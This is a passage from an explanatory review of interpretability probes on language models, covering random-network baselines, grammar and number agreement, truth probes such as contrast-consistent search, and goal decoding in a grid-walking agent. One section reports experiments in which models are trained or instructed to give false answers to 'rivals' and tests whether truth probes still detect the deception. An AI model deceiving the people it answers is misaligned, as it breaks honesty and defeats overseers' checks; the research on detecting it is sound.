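On the first four tests, the character-sum model either beat the hidden-word model or came within four points of it. The architecture and the probe can't explain these scores, since the untrained network had the same architecture and scored far lower. The results suggest that the network learns what these probes measure during training, but that it can do so without being trained to predict whole words.

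Alajrami and Aletras conclude that the text and the size of the model may matter more than the task, and that models mainly learn which words occur together. Their main comparison held the text fixed, so it could not measure how much the text matters. The character-sum task is also more linguistic than it looks. The remainder depends only on the hidden word, so the best possible prediction of remainder c is

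P(c | context) = Σ P(word | context), summed over all words with remainder c

To do this well, the network has to work out which words could fill the gap, just as in the usual task. A context that calls for a plural noun changes which words are likely, and therefore which remainders are likely, so grammatical information helps the network in both tasks.

Only the random labels remove this incentive, because nothing in the sentence predicts them. The full-size model trained on them scored much lower, as one would expect if learning to predict the words is what matters. But a smaller, eight-layer network did surprisingly well with random labels. Its probe scores on tense were 86.1% when the network was trained on random labels and 85.9% when it was trained on hidden words. On the number of the object, they were 85.7% and 83.7%. Training on random labels doesn't reward a network for learning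 grammar, so scores this high on tense and number are poor evidence that a network has learned it. Without an untrained eight-layer network for comparison, we can't tell how much of these scores comes from the architecture and the probe.

The pretraining task made a larger difference when Alajrami and Aletras trained the full-size models further to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the hidden-word model scored 52.8, the character-sum model 42.0 and the random-label model 15.1. Models with similar probe scores can therefore differ in how well they learn to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

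### Choosing the grammatical sentence

Researchers can also test a language model's grammar without a probe. They take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The dogs near the tree are barking" and "The dogs near the tree is barking", and check which one the model assigns a higher probability. The sentence's probability is calculated from the probabilities the model gives to its words, so the test requires no training on grammatical labels. A random model's preference between "is" and "are" should not depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, so the model will be right about half the time if the two kinds of subject are equally common.

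The word "tree" makes the example harder because it is singular and closer to the verb than "dogs". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is". Researchers have used such distracting nouns for decades with human subjects, who also make more mistakes as the number of distractors grows. *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) also replaces the subject with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs", so a model can't have memorised which verbs go with them.

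Current models do well on standard pairs. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 1 billion to 3.4 billion weights, in 128 combinations of model, language and construction. The constructions were number agreement, the choice between "he" and "she", and questions with a missing object, as in "what she saw". Accuracy was at least 90% in 115 of the combinations and below 80% in only one.

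If probes measured the grammar that models use, models with better probe scores should choose a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one more often. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 32 pretrained models. It compared how accurately probes recovered the links between words in a sentence's grammatical tree with how often the models chose correctly on BLiMP, a collection of 67,000 English sentence pairs. With the main probe, a model that scored one point higher on the probe scored only 0.13 points higher on BLiMP, and the relationship was not statistically significant. For subject–verb agreement, the relationship was slightly negative.

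They also examined some of the hardest pairs one by one. For subject-verb agreement, they checked whether the probe had found the link between the subject and the verb, and whether the model had chosen the right verb. The probe and the model both succeeded or both failed in only 40% to 60% of cases. Probe scores predicted the models' choices for only one kind of grammar, agreement between a noun and a word such as "himself". Agarwal and colleagues advise caution even about this result, because a control probe that measured only similarity in word meaning predicted choices on a different set of BLiMP pairs, which test irregular word forms. A single correlation of this kind is therefore weak evidence that the models' choices depend on the syntax that the probe recovers.

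The probes may still be useful for comparing trained models with untrained ones, because all 32 models had been pretrained, and when models differ little in ability, even a good measure will correlate weakly with their performance. But Agarwal and colleagues show that a probe score is a poor substitute for testing a model's choices. A model could store a sentence's tree in a form that the probe misses, or it could choose the right verb without building the whole tree.

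### Changing a noun's number inside the model

Correct choices show that a model handles agreement, but not how. Causal tests can show whether it relies on an internal record of the subject's number. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested six models, from GPT-2 Small with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. He measured each model's preference for plural verbs by

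f = (score of "are" + score of "were") − (score of "is" + score of "was")

where the scores are the outputs that the model turns into probabilities for the next word.

An ordinary probe looks for a direction that predicts the label. Schiffman looked for directions that meet two conditions: the model's states vary along the direction from sentence to sentence, and a small movement along it changes f. The second condition excludes information that the states contain but that doesn't affect the choice of verb. A random encoder has a lot of this kind of information.

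A single direction was enough in all six models. Let q be a unit vector in that direction, and let z = q · h be the position of a state h along it. Replacing h with h − zq, which removes the direction and leaves the rest of the state unchanged, made agreement worse. Reversing the sign of z made the models prefer singular verbs after plural subjects and plural verbs after singular ones, including throughout freely generated text. General damage to the state is an unlikely explanation, because damage would not reliably produce the opposite verb. Removing a randomly chosen direction from GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional states would also take away only about 0.13% of a state's squared length on average.

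Boguraev and colleagues reached a similar result by a different route and across languages. They recorded a state b from a sentence such as "The man near the cabinet" and a state s from "The men near the cabinet". They then changed b only along one direction a, of length 1:

b′ = b + (s · a − b · a) a

The researchers trained a direction on a few hundred sentence pairs so that shifting the model's activations along it would make the model switch from "is" to "are". A trained direction raises the same worry as a trained probe, because it might affect the output in some general way that has nothing to do with grammatical number. They therefore also tested whether the shift affected the model's choice between unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". Then they applied directions trained in one language to sentences in others.

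Directions transferred between languages significantly better than to these controls in all four models (p < 0.05, corrected for multiple tests), and they transferred best between languages with similar syntax. They also worked on verbs not used to train them, so they were not just mapping "is" to its counterparts. A direction fitted to arbitrary features of English sentences would be unlikely to control verbs in Bulgarian. Boguraev and colleagues also trained only on sentences where the model already chose correctly, which a random model would do only by chance.

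In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders to trace the process in more detail in Pythia-70M. They found one group of features on plural nouns, another on plural subjects and a third that leads the model to produce a plural verb. When they removed the plural features from a plural noun, such as "men" in "the men in the park", the model produced singular verbs. When they added those features to a singular noun, it produced plural verbs. Features for the singular were less effective, which suggests that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. Two larger models gave similar results.

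Pythia-70M also has features that activate on plural nouns but don't affect the verb when Solinsky and Pakhomov change them. A probe for grammatical number could score highly by relying on any of these. Random encoders show the same gap between containing information and using it, but here it occurs in a trained model and for a property the model does use.

The claim that these models know the grammar of number agreement no longer depends on probe scores. The models use an internal record of the subject's number to choose the right verb, and changing that record changes the verb as English grammar predicts. This satisfies the criterion of use, which a random language model fails. It does not justify the broader claim that they know syntax, because agreement may be an easy case. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, found that reported accuracies were higher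 for agreement and part of speech than for negation and argument structure, which is the pattern of subjects and objects that a verb requires. Claiming that models know negation or argument structure would require the same kind of causal tests.

### Do transformers favour hierarchical rules?

A model's grammar could come from its training text or from an architecture that makes the right rules easy to learn. Linguists have long studied this question in children by looking at how they form questions. To turn "The girl can see the boy who has left" into a question, a speaker moves "can" to the front. This fits both a linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and a hierarchical rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "The boy who has left can swim", the hierarchical rule gives "Can the boy who has left swim?", but the linear rule gives "Has the boy who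 left can swim?"

If researchers train a network only on sentences where the rules agree, the data do not determine which one it should learn, so its answers on sentences where the rules disagree reveal its inductive bias. As *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) recounts, McCoy, Frank and Linzen found in 2020 that standard recurrent networks, which include LSTMs, did not learn the hierarchical rule from such data. Networks that also received each sentence's grammatical tree did learn it. The architecture could therefore create a preference for the hierarchical rule, but only when the researchers provided the trees.

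Later experiments with transformers point to the data and the training task. According to *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), Mueller and colleagues pretrained transformers on ordinary text, such as Wikipedia or speech addressed to children, and then trained them on the ambiguous questions. With enough pretraining, the transformers generalised hierarchically. Mueller and Linzen found that models learned to do so more readily when they started with the simpler language that adults use with children.

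*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) shows that this preference can also arise without separate pretraining. It compares five training tasks on five datasets, and only language modelling (predicting each next word) consistently led transformers to hierarchical rules, so the architecture alone did not produce the preference under every task. This need not contradict Alajrami and Aletras's finding that the pretraining task made little difference, because they measured what a probe could decode. An encoder may contain enough information for either rule, whichever one the network follows. Their character-sum task also rewarded much the same knowledge as predicting words.

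The paper explains the preference by comparing grammars that could have produced the training data D. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a grammar G given the data is

P(G | D) ∝ P(D | G) × P(G)

The first factor measures how well the grammar fits the sentences, and the second is higher for simpler grammars. On the datasets where transformers generalised hierarchically, the hierarchical grammars that fit the data were often simpler than the linear ones. When the researchers used data for which a linear grammar had the higher probability, the transformers no longer generalised hierarchically. So transformers seem to be biased towards simple explanations of their training text rather than towards hierarchical ones, and natural language is simplest to describe with a hierarchy. If this is right, the architecture and the training task give transformers a general bias towards simplicity, and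 the text determines which grammar they learn.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* found that some parts of the trained networks followed the linear rule and others followed the hierarchical one. Both kinds of part persisted throughout training, even as the whole network's answers came closer to one of the rules. Finding a component that follows the hierarchical rule therefore doesn't show that the whole network does. A researcher still has to test the network on sentences where the two rules give different answers.

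## What follows for the claim that a language model knows what is true?

A random encoder that does well on parts of speech should still fail to separate true statements from false ones, because a sentence's wording reveals much of its grammar but rarely whether it is true.

### True and false statements in a random Llama

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model random weights, ran statements about classes of animals through it, and recorded the vector at each statement's last token in layer 12. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of the statements to separate true from false, and tested them on the rest.

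They measured success by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(s_true > s_false) + ½ P(s_true = s_false)

Suppose a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two false ones 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a true statement with a false one, and the true statement scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly but in reverse.

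On the random network, two linear probes, logistic regression and a support vector machine, each scored 0.50. A small neural network scored 0.52, and a probe that uses the difference between the average vectors for true and false statements scored 0.58. With the pretrained weights, all four scored 1.0. Even the 0.58 may be noise, because with 50 test statements, half of them true, a probe with no information would typically score about 0.08 above or below 0.5.

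For these statements and probes, the result counts against all three explanations of a tie. Pretraining raised the AUROC by at least 0.42, so "never learned" is wrong. The random network did no better than chance, which counts against "architecture-supplied". The probes failed to construct the property from the random network's vectors, but a strict test of "probe-constructed" would give the probe the words themselves. Garg's input floors come close to that test, and they were near chance on most truth datasets.

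The result covers one dataset, one layer and one model. Bao and colleagues chose layer 12 because the pretrained Llama separates true from false statements best there, but a random network might do better at another layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) treats the choice of layer and token as a key question for any truth probe. Probing the last token also favours the pretrained network, which has learned to gather information there from the whole statement. Attention in a random transformer is nearly uniform, so the animal's name may have little effect on the last token's representation. Probing every token would be a harder test, as would using number comparisons, which need no outside knowledge.

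Bao and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is a product of pretraining. Their experiment supports the slightly different claim that pretraining made these true and false statements separable. Pretraining could have done this by teaching the network which words occur together. "Salmon" presumably occurs near "fish" more often than near "bird", and a probe that read this association would also score 1.0. Comparison with a random encoder can't show whether the probe reads truth or association, because a random encoder has learned neither.

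### Random probes on a trained encoder

Bao and colleagues put a trained probe on a random encoder, which tests what pretraining contributed. Putting a random probe on a trained encoder, as other researchers do, tests what training the probe contributed. People easily confuse the two because both are called a "random baseline".

The random probe became important because of contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that trains probes without labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced it. Burns, Ye and colleagues wanted to find what a model represents as true even when its output is false or people can't check the answer. CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the network's vector for each. It then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from each "Yes" vector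 and the average "No" vector from each "No" vector, which removes most of the difference due to the last word.

A linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, the loss is 0.25.

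The loss does not depend on which answer is correct, so a probe can reach zero loss by getting every question right or every question wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore scored the predictions both as given and reversed, and kept the better result. On average over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When they put wrongly answered questions before the prompt, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%.

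In 2023, Roger measured the accuracy of CCS probes that still had their random starting weights. They averaged about 75% on some easy datasets. Keeping the better of two scores guarantees at least 50%, but it doesn't explain a result this high. Trained CCS probes did better than the random ones, but the margin was smaller than their margin over 50%. Roger's result is consistent with the near-chance scores from the random Llama, because his probes were random but his encoders were pretrained.

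Burns replied that the random probes' success could be further evidence that the feature is prominent in the vectors. He also pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% cuts the errors to a fifth, and he doubted that random probes would do so well on most models and datasets.

A short calculation supports the point about prominence. For each question, let d be the difference between the two vectors after the averages have been subtracted. The probe answers "yes" when its weights θ give a positive value for θ · d, because p⁺ is then larger than p⁻. Suppose a share r of the variation in d lies along one direction that separates the two correct answers, and the rest is noise spread over many other directions. If half the correct answers are "yes", the average accuracy of a random θ, scored the better way round, is

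½ + arcsin(√r) / π

The formula gives a random probe a score of 53% when the feature accounts for 1% of the variation, 60% when it accounts for 10%, and 75% when it accounts for half. Real vectors will not fit the formula's assumptions exactly, but a random probe that scores 75% suggests a very prominent feature. The formula holds for any feature that divides the questions in two, so a high score doesn't show that the feature is truth.

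Roger also looked for more directions by running CCS repeatedly, with each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. Burns wanted to know whether the 20 probes sort the questions in much the same way, since he would then treat them as equivalent. But Roger could reduce accuracy to chance by removing a single direction, the difference between the average true and false vectors. The information therefore lay along one line, and each CCS probe had captured only part of it.

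### Prominent features other than truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) adopted the random probe as a floor in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, and then asked whether CCS finds truth at all. Burns and colleagues had argued that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency conditions. Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes/no feature of the questions satisfies them. Let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if not, and suppose the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

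L = [h − h]² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The feature could be whether the question contains the letter k. A linear probe may not be able to compute every such feature, and training may not find the ones it can, so the proof does not show what CCS will find in practice.

They tested that with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, which had to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%. Many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy and others did not, though the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two standard methods, one that finds the direction of greatest variation and one that sorts the vectors into two clusters, also picked out the added word.

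Real prompts rarely end in "Banana", so the researchers next inserted a character's opinion, again chosen at random: "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative". The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The third experiment involved classifying texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's general view without giving her answer to each question. On texts about companies, where her view mattered, almost half of the CCS probes learned her opinion.

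A plot of the Chinchilla vectors shows that they still contained the review's sentiment, but less prominently than the inserted feature. CCS first has to remove one prominent difference, the one between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the method then assumes the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The consistency conditions may contribute little beyond finding that difference. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation that taking the direction of greatest variation achieves 97% to 98% of CCS's performance in the original experiments.

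A random encoder would be a useful control for such methods, because the added word and Alice's stated opinion are both in the prompt. If CCS found the same division in a random network, the division would not be evidence of anything the model learned in pretraining.

### Statements with "not"

Labels stop the probe from simply finding the most prominent feature, but labels for truth are also labels for anything that coincides with truth in the training examples. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) demonstrates this problem with a small neural network that Azaria and Mitchell had designed to separate true from false statements. The network failed on negated versions of the statements it had learned from.

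A probe that reads only the association between "Paris" and "France" would give "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" the same high score. Its AUROC could be 1 on ordinary statements but would be 0 on negated ones, because the strongest associations there occur in the false statements.

Bao and colleagues argue that the cause lies in weaker models, not in the probes. For each of six topics and eight Llama models, they trained four probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes failed on all six topics with the two versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with the version of Llama-3.1-70B trained to follow instructions. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a topic on which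 the probe barely beat chance counts as much as one it handled perfectly.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They trained new probes on the negated statements, and these probes separated true from false as well as before. They therefore attributed the failure to Levinstein and Herrmann's trained probe rather than to the network's representations.

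The two experiments test different things. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The product t × n then stands for the association, since it is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Suppose the network stores t along one direction and t × n along another, and the probe gives them positive weights α and β:

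score = αt + βtn

On ordinary statements this equals (α + β)t, so any positive weights work. On negated statements it equals (α − β)t, so the ranking reverses if β is larger than α. Bao and colleagues' test therefore shows whether the probe relied more on truth than on association. A new probe trained only on negated statements can succeed with association alone, by giving it a negative weight. A network that ignored "not" would pass Haller and colleagues' negation test, so their result can't show that the network represents the truth of negated statements.

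Training on both ordinary and negated statements is a better remedy, because association then no longer matches the labels. Bürger and colleagues did this in 2024 and found that a direction learned from ordinary statements alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on negation. Adding negated statements separates the two.

### Typos, word order and translation

Haller and colleagues' main experiments changed how a statement looks while trying to keep its meaning, so they did not involve negation. The researchers added typos or stray punctuation, reordered the words like the film character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translated the statement into French or Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a fall in the score can't come from applying an old probe to unfamiliar text.

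On the original statements about cities, animals and similar topics, their probes for an 8-billion-weight Llama had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The scores fell as the altered text became less like the model's training data, which they measured by perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(word piece | earlier word pieces) )

where N is the number of word pieces and P is the probability that the model gives each one. Perplexity is high when the text surprises the model. Translation was an exception, since it lowered the scores sharply without making the text more surprising.

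The pattern appeared across four model families and four datasets, but its strength varied. The smallest Gemma model tested showed almost no decline. The largest Llama, with 70 billion weights, declined most, although the largest Llamas had done best on negation in Bao and colleagues' tests. Greater ability therefore doesn't seem to make a truth representation more robust in every respect.

Some of the decline may come from the alterations themselves. A typo can turn one name into another, and machine translation makes mistakes. Reordering keeps the same words but also lowered the scores, which is harder to explain this way. Scores fell about as steeply for questions the model had answered correctly in their usual form. When the researchers asked the model itself whether each statement was true, its answers also became less reliable, so the problem was not confined to probes.

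Haller and colleagues infer that models rely on a statement's superficial resemblance to their training data. Resemblance alone can't distinguish a true statement from an equally familiar false one, so the models' success on familiar statements is still real. But this reliance limits what a near-perfect probe score shows, because a person who knows that salmon are fish should recognise the same claim in another word order. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of coherence requires this too.

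### When the true answer is always the expected answer

In the tests with "not", truth and association coincided because the probe had learned only from ordinary statements. Jayabahu (2026) describes a similar problem, called perfect aliasing, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. Someone may train a truth probe to detect false answers using only cases where the model is supposed to answer truthfully. The truth and the prescribed answer are always the same in those cases, so the probe might have learned either.

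He studied it with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the correct bit and a rival the opposite one.

| Who asks | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns the letters to 0 and 1 afresh each time, so the probe can't succeed by reading which letter comes next. If we train one probe on ally trials to predict the truth and another to predict the prescribed answer, both get the same vectors with the same labels and end up identical. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Every pair of trials that the probe ranks correctly for one label is in the wrong order for the other, so

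AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game until it gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained on ally trials then had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. The prescribed answer to a rival is the false one, so the same probe had an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. The model's vectors still contained the truth, as Jayabahu showed by training a probe on ally and rival trials together, labelled with the true bit, which scored 1.000 on the same rival trials.

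The second probe must have used more than the prescribed answer and the identity of the person asking. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for an ally and the opposite for a rival, so it is another case of "exactly one of two", which a linear probe can't compute from those two features.

Aliasing does not determine which label a probe will follow. In two other trained models, which gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, the probe trained on ally trials still ranked rival trials mostly by the truth, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another experiment, Jayabahu instructed Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals and compared two probes trained on ally trials under differently worded instructions. Both were perfect on new ally trials under one of those instructions but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on rival trials. Good results on truthful cases therefore did not show which probe would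 work on false ones.

The better probe was trained on more data as well as an additional kind of trial. It learned from about 700 examples, while the ally-trained probe learned from about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts of data. The remedy also requires examples where the model answers falsely and someone knows the truth, and these may not exist for a model that nobody has caught answering falsely.

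The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of the input, which random layers could also pass on. Jayabahu therefore ran a version in which the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. With Gemma, a stated bit was readable by layer 4. When the model had to work out the bit, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. This delay is good evidence against simple copying, but untrained layers can also combine features. Running the same test on a copy of Gemma with random weights would show directly whether pretraining was needed.

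Even a perfect score did not show that the model used the direction the probe had found. When Jayabahu added this direction to the trained Gemma's vectors, at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals became truthful. Adding the ally-trained probe's direction changed the answers much more in a Gemma that he had only instructed to deceive, although that probe was far worse at reading the truth.

### How predicting words could produce a truth direction

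Next-word prediction does not reward truth as such, so if pretraining does teach a network to separate truth from falsehood, we need to explain why. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that this happens because false statements tend to occur near other false statements, so detecting one helps a model predict what follows. For example, "the earth is flat" becomes more likely after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

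They checked this in a collection of news articles, where writers described 2.09% of events as certainly not having happened. If such events were scattered independently, two events from the same article would both be of this kind 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high. This measures denied events more than false claims by the writers, so it is only indirect support.

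Their toy model receives sequences of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct. In the rest both are random. When there are many possible attributes, knowing which kind of sequence it is in saves the model, on the last attribute, an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

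bits. That is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are, so the incentive remains even if falsehoods are rare.

The simplest version has one attention layer, which averages what it receives from the earlier tokens and then normalises the result. For the subject "capital of France", the trained layer adds the expected answer, "Paris", and subtracts the subject. For the attribute "Paris", it adds the subject and subtracts "Paris". These contributions cancel if the subject and attribute match, but not if the text gives "Rome" instead, so the vector is longer in that case.

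Suppose a true pair leaves only the token's own vector and its position vector, which are perpendicular and each have length 1, so the squared length of their sum is 2. A false pair leaves four more such parts, so the squared length is 6. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which shrinks the position part to 1/√2 = 0.71 in the true case and 1/√6 = 0.41 in the false one. A linear probe can separate the two cases using that number alone. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation, no linear probe could separate them at that token. The same effect makes the model more confident about the second attribute after a true pair.

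Normalisation is part of the architecture, but the cancellation depends on learned facts. In a version where all the weights were trainable and 99% of training sequences were true, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 steps, but the truth encoding appeared only after about 7,500. When every training sequence was true, the encoding didn't appear in that version, though it did in the simplest version with attention fixed.

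Ravfogel and colleagues also followed a real language model, Pythia-6.9B, through its pretraining. They gave it groups of factual statements in which the earlier ones were all true or all false, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases. They recorded how often the model completed a fact correctly.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 0.383 |
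| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Step 0 is the network with its original random weights, so the first row adds a second model and another dataset to Bao and colleagues' evidence that truth isn't decodable before training. The later rows fit the account less well than the toy model does, because the probe improves while the model is still learning facts. In Pythia, the separation grows gradually over many layers, and Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation produces it. The toy model shows one way that word prediction can lead to a truth direction, but real models may have developed theirs differently.

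One study tested whether the pretrained model Llama3-8B uses the direction that separates true statements from false ones, using facts about which languages people speak. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding three times the difference between the average true and false vectors to one layer tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. This is evidence that the model uses the direction. Adding a random vector of the same length would be a useful control, since large changes to a layer can affect the output in many ways.

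In the toy model, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in the training data. A network trained this way would mark a widespread misconception as true and a little-known correction as false. Most truth datasets consist of simple facts about cities, animals and chemical elements, where truth and common opinion almost always agree. Testing which of the two a probe tracks therefore requires statements that most people get wrong.

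## What follows for claims about a language model's own goals?

A researcher can label statements as true or false without looking at the model being tested, but labels for the model's own goals have to come from its instructions, its actions or its training.

### Prompt goals, plans and standing goals

A prompt goal is stated in the prompt, such as "reach the square marked G". A plan is the series of steps a model chooses while it acts, such as two moves up and three to the right. A standing goal is one that training has put into the weights, so the model pursues it regardless of the prompt. A shopping assistant that steered every conversation towards one brand without being told to would have a standing goal.

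A random encoder could match a pretrained one when a probe looks for goals stated in the prompt, because random layers preserve nearly all of the information in the text. The random encoder makes no plans, but a probe might still use its output to predict the trained model's plans. For example, if the trained model nearly always takes the shortest route through a grid, its moves follow from the grid's layout, which random layers can pass on to the probe.

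If a language model pursues the same goal on every input, every example has the same label. A probe can then always be right without using the vectors, so the pretrained and random encoders get the same perfect score.

### A map of the grid in GPT-OSS-20B

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a goal given in the prompt and the plans that follow from it. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, was given a text grid with one symbol per square. The prompt explained the symbols and told the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible. The model wrote out some reasoning, chose one move (up, down, left or right), and then received the updated grid.

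The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 squares and from open layouts to mazes. The model made fewer optimal moves on larger and denser grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping its start and goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just heading for one corner.

To find out what the model represented, Arghal and colleagues recorded its vectors at the last few tokens of the prompt, before any reasoning. They trained a probe to name what was on a given square from one of these vectors and the square's coordinates. On 11×11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1% of the time and a nonlinear probe 75.7%. The nonlinear probe tended to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, but its single best guess was on average less than two squares from the true goal, even on the largest grids.

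Arghal and colleagues infer from the gap between the probes that the network stores the map in a nonlinear form. But this linear probe would have failed in any case. For a square at (x, y), the difference between its scores for "goal" and "open floor" is

u · h + ax + by + c

where h is the network's vector, and u, a, b and c are fixed once the probe has been trained. Moving from one square to another changes this difference by the same amount in every grid, whatever h contains. Suppose that square 1 holds the goal and square 2 is open floor in one grid, and the reverse is true in another. The difference must then be larger at square 1 in the first grid and larger at square 2 in the second, which is impossible. The probe would fail on such pairs even if h listed the goal's coordinates outright. A separate linear probe for each square, like the separate classification of each tile in the Othello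 experiments, would test the claim fairly.

The prompt contains the whole map, so a program that looked up each square there would score 100%. The probe can therefore only show that the network carried part of the map forward to the end of the prompt. The paper doesn't report results for an untrained copy of the network, which would have tested whether this required pretraining.

The result of that test is hard to predict. Attention in a random transformer is nearly uniform, so each square and its place in the grid would leave only a faint trace in the vectors at the end of a long prompt. If a nonlinear probe still scored about 75%, that trace was enough. If its score fell to what the coordinates alone allow, pretraining must have taught the network to gather information about the grid in those vectors. The score from coordinates alone may be fairly high, because the outer squares in the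 paper's example prompts are all walls, and on an 11×11 grid that would determine 40 of the 121 squares.

Arghal and colleagues treat the decoded map as the model's belief about the grid, and use it to explain the model's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid would have been right on the decoded map. This suggests that the model was pursuing its goal with inaccurate beliefs about where things were. But averaged over the grid sizes, 86.9% of all moves were optimal on the true grid and only 82.5% on the decoded map, and moves that looked wrong on the map were usually right on the true grid. Much of the map's inaccuracy may therefore come from the probe. Random errors in the map would also make some wrong moves look right by chance, because on an open floor two of the four moves often lead towards the goal. The 57.9% needs to be compared with the share of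 wrong moves that would look right if the goal were displaced at random.

### Decoding the next ten moves

Decoding plans was harder, because the labels were the moves the model went on to make. Each decoder was a small transformer that took three of the model's vectors and predicted up to ten moves at once. Arghal and colleagues trained versions with one, two and four layers on 3,000 runs through the grids. They counted a prediction of N moves as correct only if all N were right.

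Using vectors from before the reasoning, the two-layer decoder correctly predicted the first move 41.5% of the time and the first five moves 7.3% of the time. Using vectors from after the reasoning, it correctly predicted the first move 66.5% of the time but did worse on sequences of five or more moves. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the network from a rough long-range plan towards the next move.

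They compared these scores with blind guessing, which gets one move right 25% of the time and five moves right 0.1% of the time. That baseline is too easy for the longer sequences, because someone who walks through a grid often keeps going in the same direction. Suppose the model repeats its last move 65% of the time. A decoder that predicts the first move correctly 41.5% of the time, and then simply repeats it, gets all five right with a probability of about

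0.415 × 0.65⁴ = 0.074

That is as good as the actual decoder. Predicting all ten moves at once does not prevent this, because each prediction uses the same three vectors and can independently pick up the direction of the goal from them. Arghal and colleagues predicted the moves together so that later predictions could not build on earlier ones.

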